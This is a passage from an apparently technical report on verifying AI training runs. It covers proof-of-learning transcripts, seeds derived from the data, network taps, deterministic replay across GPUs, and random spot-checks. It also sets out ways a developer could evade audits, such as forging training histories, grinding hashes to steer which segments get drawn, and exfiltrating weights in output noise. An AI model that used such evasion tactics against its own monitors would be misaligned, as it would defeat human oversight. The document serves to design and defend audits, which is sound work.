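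In a network with billions of weights, the substitute batch would have to reproduce billions of average gradients at once, which is much harder. But there are easier ways to invent a history. In the simplest, described by Choi and colleagues, the developer claims that the finished weights were the random weights it started from. A less obvious method is to start from weights chosen to lie close to the finished ones. The developer can also construct artificial training examples, or rearrange real ones, so that each step moves the weights in the desired direction.

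Choi and colleagues therefore want a transcript to be faithful and unique. A transcript is faithful if training on the recorded data really does produce the recorded checkpoints. Replaying the training tests this. A transcript is unique if the developer can't find a second data set that would lead to the same final weights through honest training.

When an audit starts from a certified checkpoint, the developer can't invent a convenient starting point for segment 601, because the certificate fixes the state at checkpoint 600. The developer can still invent the data for the 400 segments that follow.

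Early commitment narrows this gap. If the developer publishes the ordered list of batches before segment 601 begins, it has to choose batch 37 of segment 742 without knowing the weights at that point, so it can't design examples that push them in a particular direction. To get around this, the developer could first train in secret on banned data, look for an innocent list of batches that leads to the same final weights, then publish that list and pretend to begin training.

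### Deriving the seed from the data set

Choi and colleagues make that search much harder by taking the choice of order away from the developer. The random seed for the run has to come from the data set itself:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples in some initial order, ∘ joins strings end to end like ‖ above, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the developer picks to run several experiments on the same data. Two public pseudorandom generators then turn s into the initial weights and the order in which the run uses the examples. An auditor who has the hashes of the examples can recompute s and check both.

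Suppose a data set has five documents and the seed puts them in the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. Document 2 comes from a banned source, and the developer wants to claim to have used a harmless document instead. With an ordinary seed, the developer could replace document 2 in the record and leave the other four where they were. But the derived seed s depends on H(d₂), so the replacement changes s, and the order might become 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. The checkpoints come from training in the old order, so the false record is now inconsistent with them almost everywhere. In a real run, changing a single bit of one document reorders millions of others.

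The developer could try different values of s_rand until it gets an order it likes, but there are only about 4.3 billion values. Even twenty examples have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so the developer could reach only a tiny fraction of them. A very small data set gives less protection. Eight examples have only 40,320 orders, so a developer could expect to find any particular one after tens of thousands of attempts.

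The method also works for training that continues from a checkpoint. When the developer adds a new data set, it computes a new seed from that data and continues from the current weights in the resulting order. If segments 601 to 1,000 use new data, the developer needs one new seed at checkpoint 600. If they continue through the original data set, the original seed still fixes the order, and the auditor only has to confirm that segment 601 starts at the right place in it. Choi and colleagues suggest computing the seed from a Merkle tree of the data, so the developer can reveal only the examples the auditor needs.

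The formula doesn't stop the developer from inserting undeclared examples between the declared ones, so the auditor has to catch that by replaying segments. Choi and colleagues don't prove that the whole scheme is secure, and they describe their methods as an opening proposal.

Reinforcement learning is a larger gap, because the model produces much of its own training material during training. Nobody can hash those examples in advance, so the developer can't derive a seed from them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that the developer commit to the seeds the model uses to generate its answers, so that an auditor could regenerate the same answers from the committed weights.

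### Whether false histories work in practice

Later experiments suggest that an auditor can detect the known kinds of false data history. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) tested published methods for replacing the real batches in a record with others. When a method replaced a whole batch, the replay differed from the recorded checkpoint by at least 100 times the normal variation between honest repeats. An auditor who knew the size of that variation would have rejected the record.

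The evidence is weaker for small changes. When the forger replaced only one example in a batch, the error was sometimes about as small as normal variation. Auditors may also find it hard to tell how much variation is normal if they don't have the developer's hardware. The largest network in these experiments had about 5.7 million weights, far fewer than a current language model.

Suliman and colleagues also asked whether two different batches can produce exactly the same gradient. For the simple networks they analyzed, there may be infinitely many such batches if the examples can contain any numbers. Real examples have to be valid images or text, and the researchers conjecture that finding a valid substitute is computationally infeasible. Nobody has proved this, so it is still unknown whether a developer could construct a second history for a given model. The experiments are least reassuring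 when a single example is changed. The derived seed is most useful in that case, because changing one example reorders the whole data set.

### Independent witnesses

Every commitment described so far comes from the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer could produce a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place on the declared machines. To rule this out, the auditor needs some evidence from a source other than the developer.

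Network traffic can provide the commitment. A large model doesn't fit on one server, so the servers have to exchange weights, gradients or intermediate results during every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the auditor attach a passive device, called a tap, to the cables between servers. The tap copies the traffic, hashes it, and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. When the developer later repeats a step, the hashes of the new messages have to match the tap's. Alternatively, the developer's own network cards could do the hashing with signed firmware. This is easier to install but gives less protection against an opponent who can tamper with the firmware or the supply chain.

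Taps can also count the exchanges, which would expose the false step counts that Berghoff warned about without repeating any training.

However, a tap on the cables between servers can't record what happens inside a server. The chips in a server communicate over their own connections, such as Nvidia's NVLink, and developers often split each layer of a large model among those chips. This limitation matters most for small models. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of chip memory, far less than the 4.05 TB needed for the weights and Adam values of the 405-billion-weight model. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 70 GB for its weights and Adam values, so it could train inside a single server without sending anything past the tap.

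There are also practical obstacles. Communication software splits the weights and gradients into packets in ways that depend on its settings, and nobody has yet defined a stable way to match the bytes on the cable to the values they carry. No open design yet exists for a tap that can hash traffic at 400 gigabits per second.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, place the witness at the edge of the data center, where a device hashes everything that enters or leaves. The auditor receives only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of that signal to confirm that nothing else is going to the auditor. If the auditor later questions a hash, the developer has to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. The hashes would therefore include a trace of any data set that entered through the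 device, but not of one that was already in the building.

This device is meant to stop the developer from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. It doesn't observe the training itself or traffic between servers, and it would only partly prevent such leaks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits of data per second in the normal variation of its models' answers, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The design also assumes that inspectors have ruled out every other cable and radio link, and nobody has yet tested the hardware.

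A software witness can record updates inside a server that a network tap would miss, but it is less independent because it runs on the developer's own machines. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a witness that runs as a separate program alongside the training code. For every update, it records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer values and the batch, and adds them to a signed chain. To save time, it fingerprints a version of the weights compressed so that a change to only a few of them would still show up. In a test on a model with about 2 billion weights, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't forge its output or modify the program without breaking the record.

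## Replaying a training segment and comparing the result

Commitments and witnesses prevent the developer from later changing its claims about what it did. The auditor must still check whether training on the recorded batches leads from one recorded state to the next, and the direct way is to rerun those steps.

### One replay from start to finish

Suppose the auditor chooses segment 742, whose 100 steps lead from checkpoint 741 to checkpoint 742. The developer hands over the full training state at checkpoint 741, the 100 batches, the code and the settings. The auditor then does four things:

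1. Check the hashes. The auditor hashes each file and confirms that it belongs to the published record. If a hash differs, the replay stops here.
2. Restore the state. The auditor loads the weights and optimizer values, sets the step count to 74,100, returns the random-number generator to its recorded position, and starts the data at batch 74,101.
3. Run the 100 steps, using the recorded software versions and dividing the work among chips as the developer did.
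4. Compare the result with checkpoint 742.

Hashing takes little time. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a design for checking outsourced training, reports that hashing the weights and Adam values of a model with 8 billion weights took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor. Comparing the results is harder, because even an honest replay from the correct state often ends with slightly different weights.

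### Why the order of additions matters

A computer stores a number with a limited number of digits. FP32, a common 32-bit format, keeps about seven significant decimal digits and rounds after every operation. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, a paper on repeatable training, show the effect with three numbers:

(10^8 + 10^−6) − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 10^−6 = 10^−6

Near 100 million, neighboring FP32 numbers are 8 apart, so adding a millionth changes nothing. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the millionth is kept.

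Most differences are much smaller than this, but later rounding can enlarge them. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813 (shortened here) and 0.2 in FP32. Adding them from left to right gives 23.3828144, while adding 0.2 before 13.162813 gives 23.3828125. These sums first differ in the eighth digit, but in a 16-bit format they round to 23.390625 and 23.375, which differ in the fourth. The second sum is exactly halfway between those two 16-bit numbers, so a tiny change decides which way it rounds.

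### What changes the order

Training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, in which every number in the result is a sum of many products. A graphics processor (GPU) saves time by splitting such sums among its processing units and then combining the partial results. The order of the additions depends on how it does this.

Some programs use atomic addition, in which each unit adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order in which units finish depends on memory delays and other changing conditions, so two runs on the same chip can give different bits. In training, this happens mainly in the backward pass, the half of each step that computes the gradient. Qiang and colleagues trace much of this variation to attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, where hundreds of units may add to the same gradient.

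In other cases the order of additions is stable on one machine but different on another. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) separates these cases from atomic addition by running finished language models repeatedly under controlled conditions. Software libraries choose kernels (small GPU programs for one operation) based on matrix sizes, so a different batch size or library version can change how the chip groups a sum. Cankaya measured differences of 1 to 5 percent in a model's internal values between two versions of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, on the same type of chip.

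The type of chip can also affect the result. Nvidia's A100 multiplies matrices with circuits that add eight products at a time to a running total, and other generations can group the products differently. Chips also approximate functions such as exponentials slightly differently. However, Cankaya found identical results on separate cards of the same model, so ordinary manufacturing differences don't seem to matter.

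If the order of additions is stable, an auditor can reproduce it with the same chip model, the same software and a record of how the developer divided the work. For atomic additions, the developer would also have to record the order in which the partial results arrived, which nobody does in normal training.

When a run uses many chips, the chips also have to add their gradients together. The training specification that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose therefore lists the order of additions for each time the chips do this. An auditor with fewer chips could in principle calculate each chip's gradients in turn and then add them in the listed order.

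Random number generation can also make a replay differ from the original run. Srivastava and colleagues found that a standard function for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, gave inconsistent values for long inputs even with the same seed. They had to write their own version.

### How divergence limits segment length

A rounding difference in one step slightly changes the weights. The next step computes its gradient at those changed weights, so the runs can move further apart even without new rounding differences. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, using the same seed and software and turning on deterministic settings. The distance between the resulting weights still grew during training.

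If the difference grows by 10 percent at each step, it is about 7 times its original size after 20 steps and almost 14,000 times after 100. Real runs don't follow such a simple rule, but over a long enough segment, an honest replay can end up too far from the record to support any conclusion.

Short segments limit the problem because each replay starts again from a recorded checkpoint, but they require more storage. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 20 steps instead of every 100, the later part of the example run would have 2,000 segments instead of 400. For the 405-billion-weight model, the 16-bit weights and Adam values would then take up about 8,100 TB instead of 1,624 TB.

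### Accepting a result that is close enough

One way to deal with divergence is to accept small differences. Choi and colleagues measure the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. Write W(741) and W(742) for the recorded weights and Ŵ for the weights at the end of the replay. Then

error = ‖Ŵ − W(742)‖ / [ ( ‖Ŵ − W(741)‖ + ‖W(742) − W(741)‖ ) / 2 ]

The bars denote straight-line distance. The numerator is the distance between the endpoints of the replay and the record, and the denominator is the average distance the two moved from their common start.

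Suppose a network has two weights. At checkpoint 741 they are (1.00, 2.00), and the recorded values at checkpoint 742 are (1.30, 2.40), a movement of 0.5. The replay ends at (1.303, 2.396), which is 0.005 from the recorded endpoint and 0.4986 from the start. The error is 0.005 divided by the average of the two movements, 0.4993, or about 1 percent. If the weights had moved only about 0.01, the same gap would be an error of about 50 percent, which would be alarming.

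A made-up checkpoint usually produces a much larger error. If the recorded movement had the right length but ran at a right angle to the replay's, the error would be about 141 percent. Two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, so an auditor should expect roughly this error if a developer invents an endpoint at random.

The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a threshold ε with probability greater than 1 − δ over the normal variation between repeats. For example, if ε is 2 percent and δ is 1 percent, more than 99 percent of repeats must have an error below 2 percent.

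A larger ε causes fewer false alarms but more misses. The table is for an auditor who replays each of the 400 segments once. It uses hypothetical rates, with honest repeats exceeding an error of 1 percent once in 10 attempts, 2 percent once in 100, and 5 percent once in 10,000.

| Threshold ε | Expected false alarms in 400 segments | Largest total shift that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 40 | 4 segments' worth of movement |
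| 2 percent | 4 | 8 segments' worth |
| 5 percent | 0.04 | 20 segments' worth |

The last column describes a developer who moves every recorded endpoint by almost the permitted amount, always in the same direction. Each replay starts from an endpoint the developer has already moved, so no single comparison measures the total shift. Later training may partly undo this shift, but the developer could still push the model somewhere the declared data would not have taken it. Srivastava and colleagues report that records forged in later attacks have passed such comparisons, so fixed tolerances are unsafe.

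### Requiring every bit to match

The alternative is to require exact equality. The auditor hashes the state at the end of the replay and compares the hash with the one the developer published for checkpoint 742. The developer has to hand over that checkpoint only if the hashes differ. The auditor doesn't need to set a threshold, even a small shift makes the comparison fail, and rounding differences no longer limit the length of a segment.

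An exact comparison fails an honest developer if even one bit differs. The developer and the auditor must therefore get the same result from every operation, which in practice means controlling the order of additions, the rounding, or both.

Deterministic kernels produce identical results each time they run the same computation on a given type of chip. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a full set of them that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built for training and running its models. In the backward pass of attention, each processing unit adds up its results in its own area of memory, and the chip then sums those areas in a fixed order. DeepSeek's model also sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of its many sub-networks. Several chips may then try to write to the same memory at once, so the engineers set the order of the tokens in advance and keep the data from different chips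 separate.

DeepSeek also made each token's result independent of its position in the batch, which required replacing Nvidia's standard matrix library throughout. The slowdown was minimal by the company's own assessment.

Developers claimed that their training runs were reproducible before anyone needed such claims for audits. In 2022, Google said that the training of its language model PaLM was bitwise reproducible from any checkpoint.

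Attention has been the part of training that slows down most when made deterministic. FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation, has a deterministic mode in which the processing units wait their turn to add to a total. Qiang and colleagues report that this slows the backward pass of attention by as much as 37.9 percent, which they attribute mainly to bad scheduling. If every unit begins with the same block of work, they are all ready to add to the same total at about the same time and have to queue. In the improved schedule, unit 1 begins with block 1, unit 2 with block 2, and so on, and each then moves to the next block, so no two units add to the same total at once.

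Language models normally let each word draw only on earlier words, which leaves almost half of the blocks empty. The old schedule wastes most of that saving. Qiang and colleagues model a chip with n units, each of which takes time c to calculate a block and time r to add it to the total. For m attention heads (parallel copies of the operation), the times are

old schedule: about m · n · (c + r) + (n − 1) · r

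best schedule: m · (n + 1) · (c + r) / 2

For large n, the second time is about half the first. The model leaves out much of what happens on a real chip, and the measured speedup on Nvidia's H800 was at most 1.28 times. This speedup narrows the gap between deterministic and ordinary attention but doesn't close it.

### Replaying on a different kind of chip

Even with deterministic kernels, an H100 and an older GPU can produce different results, so an auditor who can't get the developer's type of chip needs another method.

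Srivastava and colleagues have the developer and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Differences between chips begin in the last digits of the 64-bit results, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if both were rounding to whole numbers, a result of 2.4999 on the developer's chip would become 2, while 2.5001 on the auditor's would become 3, and the two runs would differ from then on.

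To prevent this, the developer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor does the same and gets 2. But the auditor can't copy every rounding direction. If the developer's chip gives 3.0001 and the auditor's gives 2.9999, ordinary rounding takes both to 3, while copying the developer's rounding down would give the auditor 2. The developer therefore logs a direction only for values that lie farther than a set threshold from the number they round to, and enters "ignore" for the rest.

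With this log, the researchers got identical weights from every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from the beginning, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Using 64-bit arithmetic and rounding without the log did not produce identical weights. With the full method, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

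The log is large because the developer can't tell in advance which entries the auditor will need. For GPT-2, it had about 92 million entries per training step, and the auditor used about 20 of them. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte (3^5 is 243, and a byte can hold 256 values). With further compression, the log came to about 20 MB per step, or 2 GB for a 100-step segment.

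A developer who knew which chip the auditor would use could also manipulate the log. Twenty free choices of rounding direction in one step give about a million possible results. All would still come from the declared data and settings, so the developer couldn't insert whatever behavior it liked. Srivastava and colleagues found that differences between GPUs changed the model much less than a different order of the data did. They leave open what a developer might achieve by choosing rounding directions carefully.

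Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that the differences between chips will stay within the extra digits. They also point out that developers commonly train in 16-bit formats to save memory and computation, which is hard to combine with a method that needs higher precision. Their own solution, a software library called RepOps, fixes the order of the additions on every chip. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of the form

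C(i, j) = A(i, 1) · B(1, j) + A(i, 2) · B(2, j) + … + A(i, K) · B(K, j)

The chip may calculate different entries at the same time and in any order, because they don't affect one another. Within one entry, it must add the K products from left to right. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential. Any chip that follows the same standard for floating-point arithmetic should then produce the same bits, so no log is needed.

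The drawback is that the chip can no longer split a long sum among its units. Multiplying large matrices took about 35 percent longer on an Nvidia T4 and 60 to 70 percent longer on an Nvidia RTX 3090. RepOps also works only on a single GPU in FP32 so far, while large models train on thousands of GPUs. Arun and colleagues expect the same principle to work for sums across chips but haven't implemented this.

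An auditor could also imitate the developer's chip in software. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU, including the A100 and H100. In one test with a model of 4 billion weights, all 71 million intermediate values in an attention block matched exactly. The program only covers running a finished model, and nobody has shown that it can be extended to the backward pass. If it can, rounding errors would be useful evidence of which chips a developer used. A developer that claimed to have trained on H100s but used another type would leave the wrong pattern of errors in its checkpoints.

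### What exact replay costs today

When the developer and auditor use the same type of chip, the extra time needed for deterministic training can be small. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, with and without deterministic settings, and timed each step.

| Length of each training text, in tokens | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Extra time |
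|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6 percent |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9 percent |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2 percent |

Most of the extra time that determinism requires comes from the backward pass of attention, which takes up more of each step as the texts get longer. Matrix multiplication accounts for about 0.8 percentage points, and communication between the chips adds almost nothing. If the same percentages held for a $100 million training run, determinism would add between $1.6 million and $8.2 million.

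Methods that work across chip types slow training much more. With RepOps, training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67 percent longer on an A100 and 374 percent longer on a T4. Slowing a whole run that much would make little sense if the auditor can obtain the type of chip used in the original run.

The 1.6 to 8.2 percent range also applies to only one way of dividing the work, in which each chip stores part of the weights and collects the rest when it needs them. Developers of large models often also use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculation among the chips in a server. The chips then have to add up their partial results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fastest method of adding these results was not deterministic for messages above 128 MB. The two deterministic alternatives they tried reduced communication bandwidth by 64 and 89 percent.

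Chips can calculate while they exchange data, so a loss of 64 percent doesn't make training 64 percent slower. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say each step might take 6 to 10 percent longer, but they also think the effect could be small in typical setups. They haven't tested either estimate on a complete run. They propose a special program for these sums, since the number of chips and the size of the messages stay the same throughout training.

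These measurements come from one server. DeepSeek's experience suggests that deterministic training can work at a much larger scale, but an outside auditor would need more precise figures than DeepSeek's "minimal". For reinforcement learning, the auditor would also need to reproduce the answers that the model generated during training.

### When a hardware fault looks like cheating

Exact replay assumes that the developer's chips calculated correctly. A chip sometimes returns a wrong number without reporting an error, or a memory fault flips a single bit. Depending on which bit flips, a weight of 1.0 may become 0.5 or 1.00000012.

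Suppose such a fault changes one weight at step 50 of segment 742. The remaining 50 steps spread the effect to other weights, and the developer publishes the hash of the resulting checkpoint. When the auditor replays the segment on working chips, the hash doesn't match. The auditor would see the same mismatch if the developer had secretly trained on an extra batch.

A tolerance doesn't solve this. It would accept the smallest faults, but also deliberate changes of the same size, and a large fault would still cause a false alarm.

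The auditor should begin by repeating the segment on another machine. If the second replay matches the record, the auditor's own hardware was probably at fault. If the replays agree with each other but not with the record, the error is in the original run or in the information the developer supplied about it.

The developer can narrow this down if it published a hash after every step. In the example, steps 1 to 49 match and step 50 doesn't. If the developer also kept the state after step 50, the auditor can check its hash and replay steps 51 to 100 from there. If those steps match, only step 50 remains unexplained. Verde's procedure for settling disputes can narrow a disagreement further, to a single operation within the step.

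The auditor can then compare the recorded weights after step 50 with the correct ones. If a single weight differs by one flipped bit, a memory fault is a good explanation, since an undeclared batch would change a large share of the weights. But a fault that occurred while the chip was calculating the gradient may have changed many weights at once, which is much harder to tell from the effect of an undeclared batch.

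A dishonest developer could blame every mismatch on a hardware fault, so it makes sense for the auditor to count an unexplained step as a possible violation, even when a fault seems likely. Error logs from the chips may support the developer's account, but the developer usually controls those logs.

It is better for the developer to find faults during training. If the training is deterministic, the developer can occasionally repeat steps on other chips and return to the last good checkpoint if the results differ. The abandoned steps then appear in the record as an ordinary restart. Developers have their own reasons to do this, and DeepSeek's engineers list finding hardware problems among the benefits of determinism.

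### Whose hardware runs the replay

A replay needs the complete training state, so even an audit of one segment exposes all the weights, along with the code and settings, to whoever runs it. The developer and the auditor therefore both need to trust the hardware used for the replay.

If the auditor runs the replay, it can read the program beforehand and be sure that the steps took place, but the developer has to trust the auditor with its secrets. Choi and colleagues assume this trust and leave confidentiality to future work. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a secret model can use their method only with auditors it is willing to show the weights to. The auditor also needs enough hardware. For the 405-billion-weight model, the weights and Adam values alone would fill 51 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

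If the developer runs the replay, it can keep its secrets from the auditor, but the auditor has less reason to trust the result. The developer could skip the calculation and send back the hash it already published for checkpoint 742. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore combine a rerun on the developer's machines with a cryptographic proof that the calculation was correct. In their design, the auditor sees the published hashes, the hashes from the network taps and the proof, but never the weights or the intermediate results.

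Some chips offer a protected mode that keeps other programs out and signs a statement of what the chip ran. This could let the auditor rely on a replay run in the developer's building. Srivastava and colleagues caution that the mode slows the calculation and that all its guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

| Where the replay runs | What the auditor can see | Main risk for the developer | Main risk for the auditor |
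|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's machines | Weights, code, settings, and data for the segment | The auditor leaks them | Faults in its own hardware |
| Developer's machines, with no proof | Only the reported result | Little leaves the building | The developer never ran the steps |
| Developer's machines, with a cryptographic proof | Hashes and the proof | A flaw in the proof system reveals something | A flaw in the proof system accepts a false result |
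| Developer's machines, in protected mode | A signed statement and the result | Little leaves the building | Someone has extracted a signing key |

The parties could also put the auditor's machines in a sealed room and restrict what leaves it. Exact comparison suits this arrangement because only one bit per segment has to leave the room, to indicate a match or mismatch, which comes to 400 bits for the 400 segments in the example. The developer could control the only outgoing cable while the auditor controls the machines.

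In practice the limit might be looser, to allow for status messages and for signals that escape by other routes. Suppose up to 1,000 bits per second can leave the room. Sending out the 16-bit weights of the 405-billion-weight model would take about 205 years, but a 10 kB file describing how the developer trains its models would take 80 seconds. A limit on outgoing data can therefore protect the weights very well, but it does little to protect short secrets such as a learning-rate schedule or a new training method.

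A mismatch makes confidentiality harder to preserve. Someone has to examine the weights and intermediate results to tell whether a hardware fault or a hidden batch caused it, then explain the finding to people without access to that material. The parties need to agree before the audit on who may do this and how much they may report, because after a mismatch a dishonest developer has an incentive to claim that the relevant details are secret.

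## Choosing which segments to replay and how many

An auditor may not have the resources to replay all 400 later segments of the example run. How much a developer could have hidden then depends on how many segments the auditor replays and how the auditor chooses them.

### The chance of drawing a false segment

Call a segment false if a replay would fail to reproduce its recorded end, or if its data break the rule. Let s be the fraction of segments that are false, and suppose the auditor draws k segments at random. A single draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − s. If the draws are independent, all k miss with probability (1 − s)^k, so

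P(at least one false segment drawn) = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If 20 of the 400 later segments are false, s is 0.05. The number of draws k for a chosen miss rate is the logarithm of the miss rate divided by the logarithm of 1 − s, rounded up. For a miss rate of 5 percent, ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 is 58.4, so k is 59. With 59 draws, 0.95^59 is about 0.049, so the auditor draws at least one false segment about 95 percent of the time. These replays take 59/400, or 14.75 percent, of the computation of the later training.

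The formula allows the auditor to draw the same segment twice, which would waste a replay. Without repeats, the first draw misses with probability 380/400, the second with 379/399, and so on down to 322/342. For N segments of which m are false,

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the example this gives 96.2 percent, and 55 draws would be enough for 95 percent. The simpler formula slightly understates the auditor's chances, so it is safe to use for planning.

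| False segments among 400 | Chance that 59 draws include one | Draws needed for 95 percent | Cost of those draws, as a share of the later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.75 percent | 380 | 95 percent |
| 2 | 27 percent | 311 | 78 percent |
| 5 | 55 percent | 180 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 80 percent | 103 | 26 percent |
| 20 | 96 percent | 55 | 14 percent |
| 40 | 99.9 percent | 28 | 7 percent |

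The number of draws needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. If the later training had 4,000 segments and 200 were false, 59 draws would still catch at least one false segment about 95 percent of the time, using 1.5 percent of that training's compute.

Shavit applies similar arithmetic to chip inspections. Suppose one company owns 100,000 chips and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. They would have to examine about 2,980 chips a year to catch a run the size of PaLM, but only 60 a year to catch a projected trillion-weight version of Chinchilla, because the larger run leaves traces on a much larger share of the chips.

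These figures assume that replaying a false segment always exposes it. If the auditor accepts small differences in the weights, some false segments may pass. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which analyzes how to reward honest training, accounts for this with κ, the probability that a replay exposes a false segment. The chance of detection is then approximately 1 − (1 − κs)^k. If κ is 80 percent, 59 draws catch the developer in the example about 91 percent of the time, and the auditor needs 74 draws to get back to 95 percent.

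Each replay also adds a chance of a false alarm. If one honest replay in 100 exceeds the tolerance, an honest developer will fail at least one replay in about 45 percent of audits with 59 replays.

### Rules that a single segment can break

A developer can break some rules within a single segment, for example by training on a few banned documents, inserting a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers), or switching to the weights of another run. The 59 draws have only a 14.75 percent chance of including that segment.

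A pass is therefore poor evidence for the claim "no batch came from source X", because a developer with one bad segment would pass about six times out of seven. To rule out missing a bad segment by replay, the auditor would have to replay every segment.

The auditor can reduce the gap with checks that take little compute and cover all 400 segments: comparing hashes where segments meet, searching the committed data for material from X, and looking for jumps between checkpoints. The random draws can then catch what these checks miss. The auditor has to draw these segments in addition to any flagged as suspicious, since the formula holds only for segments drawn at random.

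Shorter segments help if the violation extends over many steps. Jin and colleagues note that smaller blocks make detection more likely at the same sampling rate. Suppose the developer falsified all 100 steps of segment 742. If the auditor divides the later training into 2,000 segments of 20 steps, the same violation covers five of them. Replaying 295 of the 2,000 segments still means repeating 14.75 percent of that training, but it catches the developer about 55 percent of the time. But the developer has to store five times as many checkpoints, and a violation that fits into 20 steps is no easier to catch.

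Penalties can also make up for a low chance of detection. In *OVIG*, the provider pays a deposit before training and loses it if a sampled interval fails. Suppose cheating brings a gain G if it succeeds and a penalty L if the auditor catches it, which happens with probability p. Cheating then loses money on average if

p · L > (1 − p) · G

At p = 0.1475, the penalty has to be at least 5.8 times the gain. *OVIG* assumes that everyone involved wants to maximize their expected payoff, which is plausible for a cloud provider trying to save on computation. But a government that wants a forbidden model for military use may not be deterred by any deposit it could be made to pay.

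### Drawing segments after the developer has committed

The formula holds only if the developer commits to its record before the draw and can't predict the result. Otherwise the developer could falsify only the segments that nobody will replay. *SciCheck* proposes using randomness that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. Anyone can then repeat the draw and confirm that the auditor didn't choose the segments to favor or harm the developer.

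The commitment itself is a bad source of randomness. If its hash determined the draw, the developer could change an unimportant byte in the record, compute the new hash, and see which segments it selected. With 20 false segments, a draw of 59 misses all of them 3.8 percent of the time, so the developer would find such a draw after about 26 attempts on average, none of which would require training.

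The developer also mustn't be able to escape an unfavorable draw by withholding a file. In Srivastava and colleagues' procedure, a trainer fails the audit if they don't supply a requested value within a set time.

*SciCheck* draws segments after each epoch to save storage, but notes a weakness in this approach. If the total number of draws is fixed and the developer sees each one as it happens, the developer can tell after the last draw that the rest of the run won't be checked. With *SciCheck*'s settings of 10 draws over 25 epochs, the last epoch contains no draw in about two out of three runs.

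More draws shorten the unchecked stretch but don't eliminate it. If an auditor of the example run revealed the 59 draws one segment at a time, the last would come on average about six segments before the end, and a developer would need only one of those six to switch models. Even before the last draw, the developer could count how many remained and wait until the risk was low. If 58 draws had appeared by segment 800, a falsified segment among the remaining 200 would have only a 0.5 percent chance of being replayed.

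*SciCheck* suggests checking each segment independently with a fixed probability. At 14.75 percent per segment, the auditor still replays 59 on average, usually between about 45 and 73. The chance of catching at least one of 20 false segments is about 96 percent, almost the same as before. Past draws can't be used to predict future ones.

Jia and colleagues originally had the auditor replay the largest weight changes in each epoch, but later attacks could evade this check. Shavit suggests that auditors could keep some additional tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that the developer has to commit to its record without knowing them. These tests can supplement random draws, but nobody can calculate their miss rate in the same way.

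### SciCheck's test on 2,700 small runs

*SciCheck* tests the sampling formula experimentally. One scientist publishes a "blueprint" with the data set, the network and the settings, then trains a model and submits the record. A second scientist verifies it in two layers.

The first layer looks at statistics without repeating the submitted training. For every batch, the first scientist records summary figures, such as the loss, the size of the gradient and how much the weights moved. The verifier trains a reference model under the same blueprint and uses its figures to train a "judge", a neural network that scores how unusual a sequence of figures is. A separate check compares the two runs' "effective signal", which measures how far the entries of the gradient point in a consistent direction:

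η = (mean of the gradient entries)² / (mean of their squares)

The second layer is a spot-check. The verifier replays 10 randomly drawn segments of 50 steps each, with a tolerance calibrated on the verifier's own run.

The researchers trained 2,700 models for the scientist being checked, 1,620 in the main experiment and 1,080 in controls that changed how the verifier trained. The models had between about 100,000 and 500,000 weights. One type classified particle physics data, another told cats from dogs, and the third, an autoencoder, compressed images of handwritten digits and reconstructed them.

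Some of the simulated scientists cheated by flipping the signs of randomly chosen gradient entries, corrupting part of the training data, or stopping training early and fabricating the rest of the record. The researchers tested each form of cheating at levels of 10, 30 and 50 percent.

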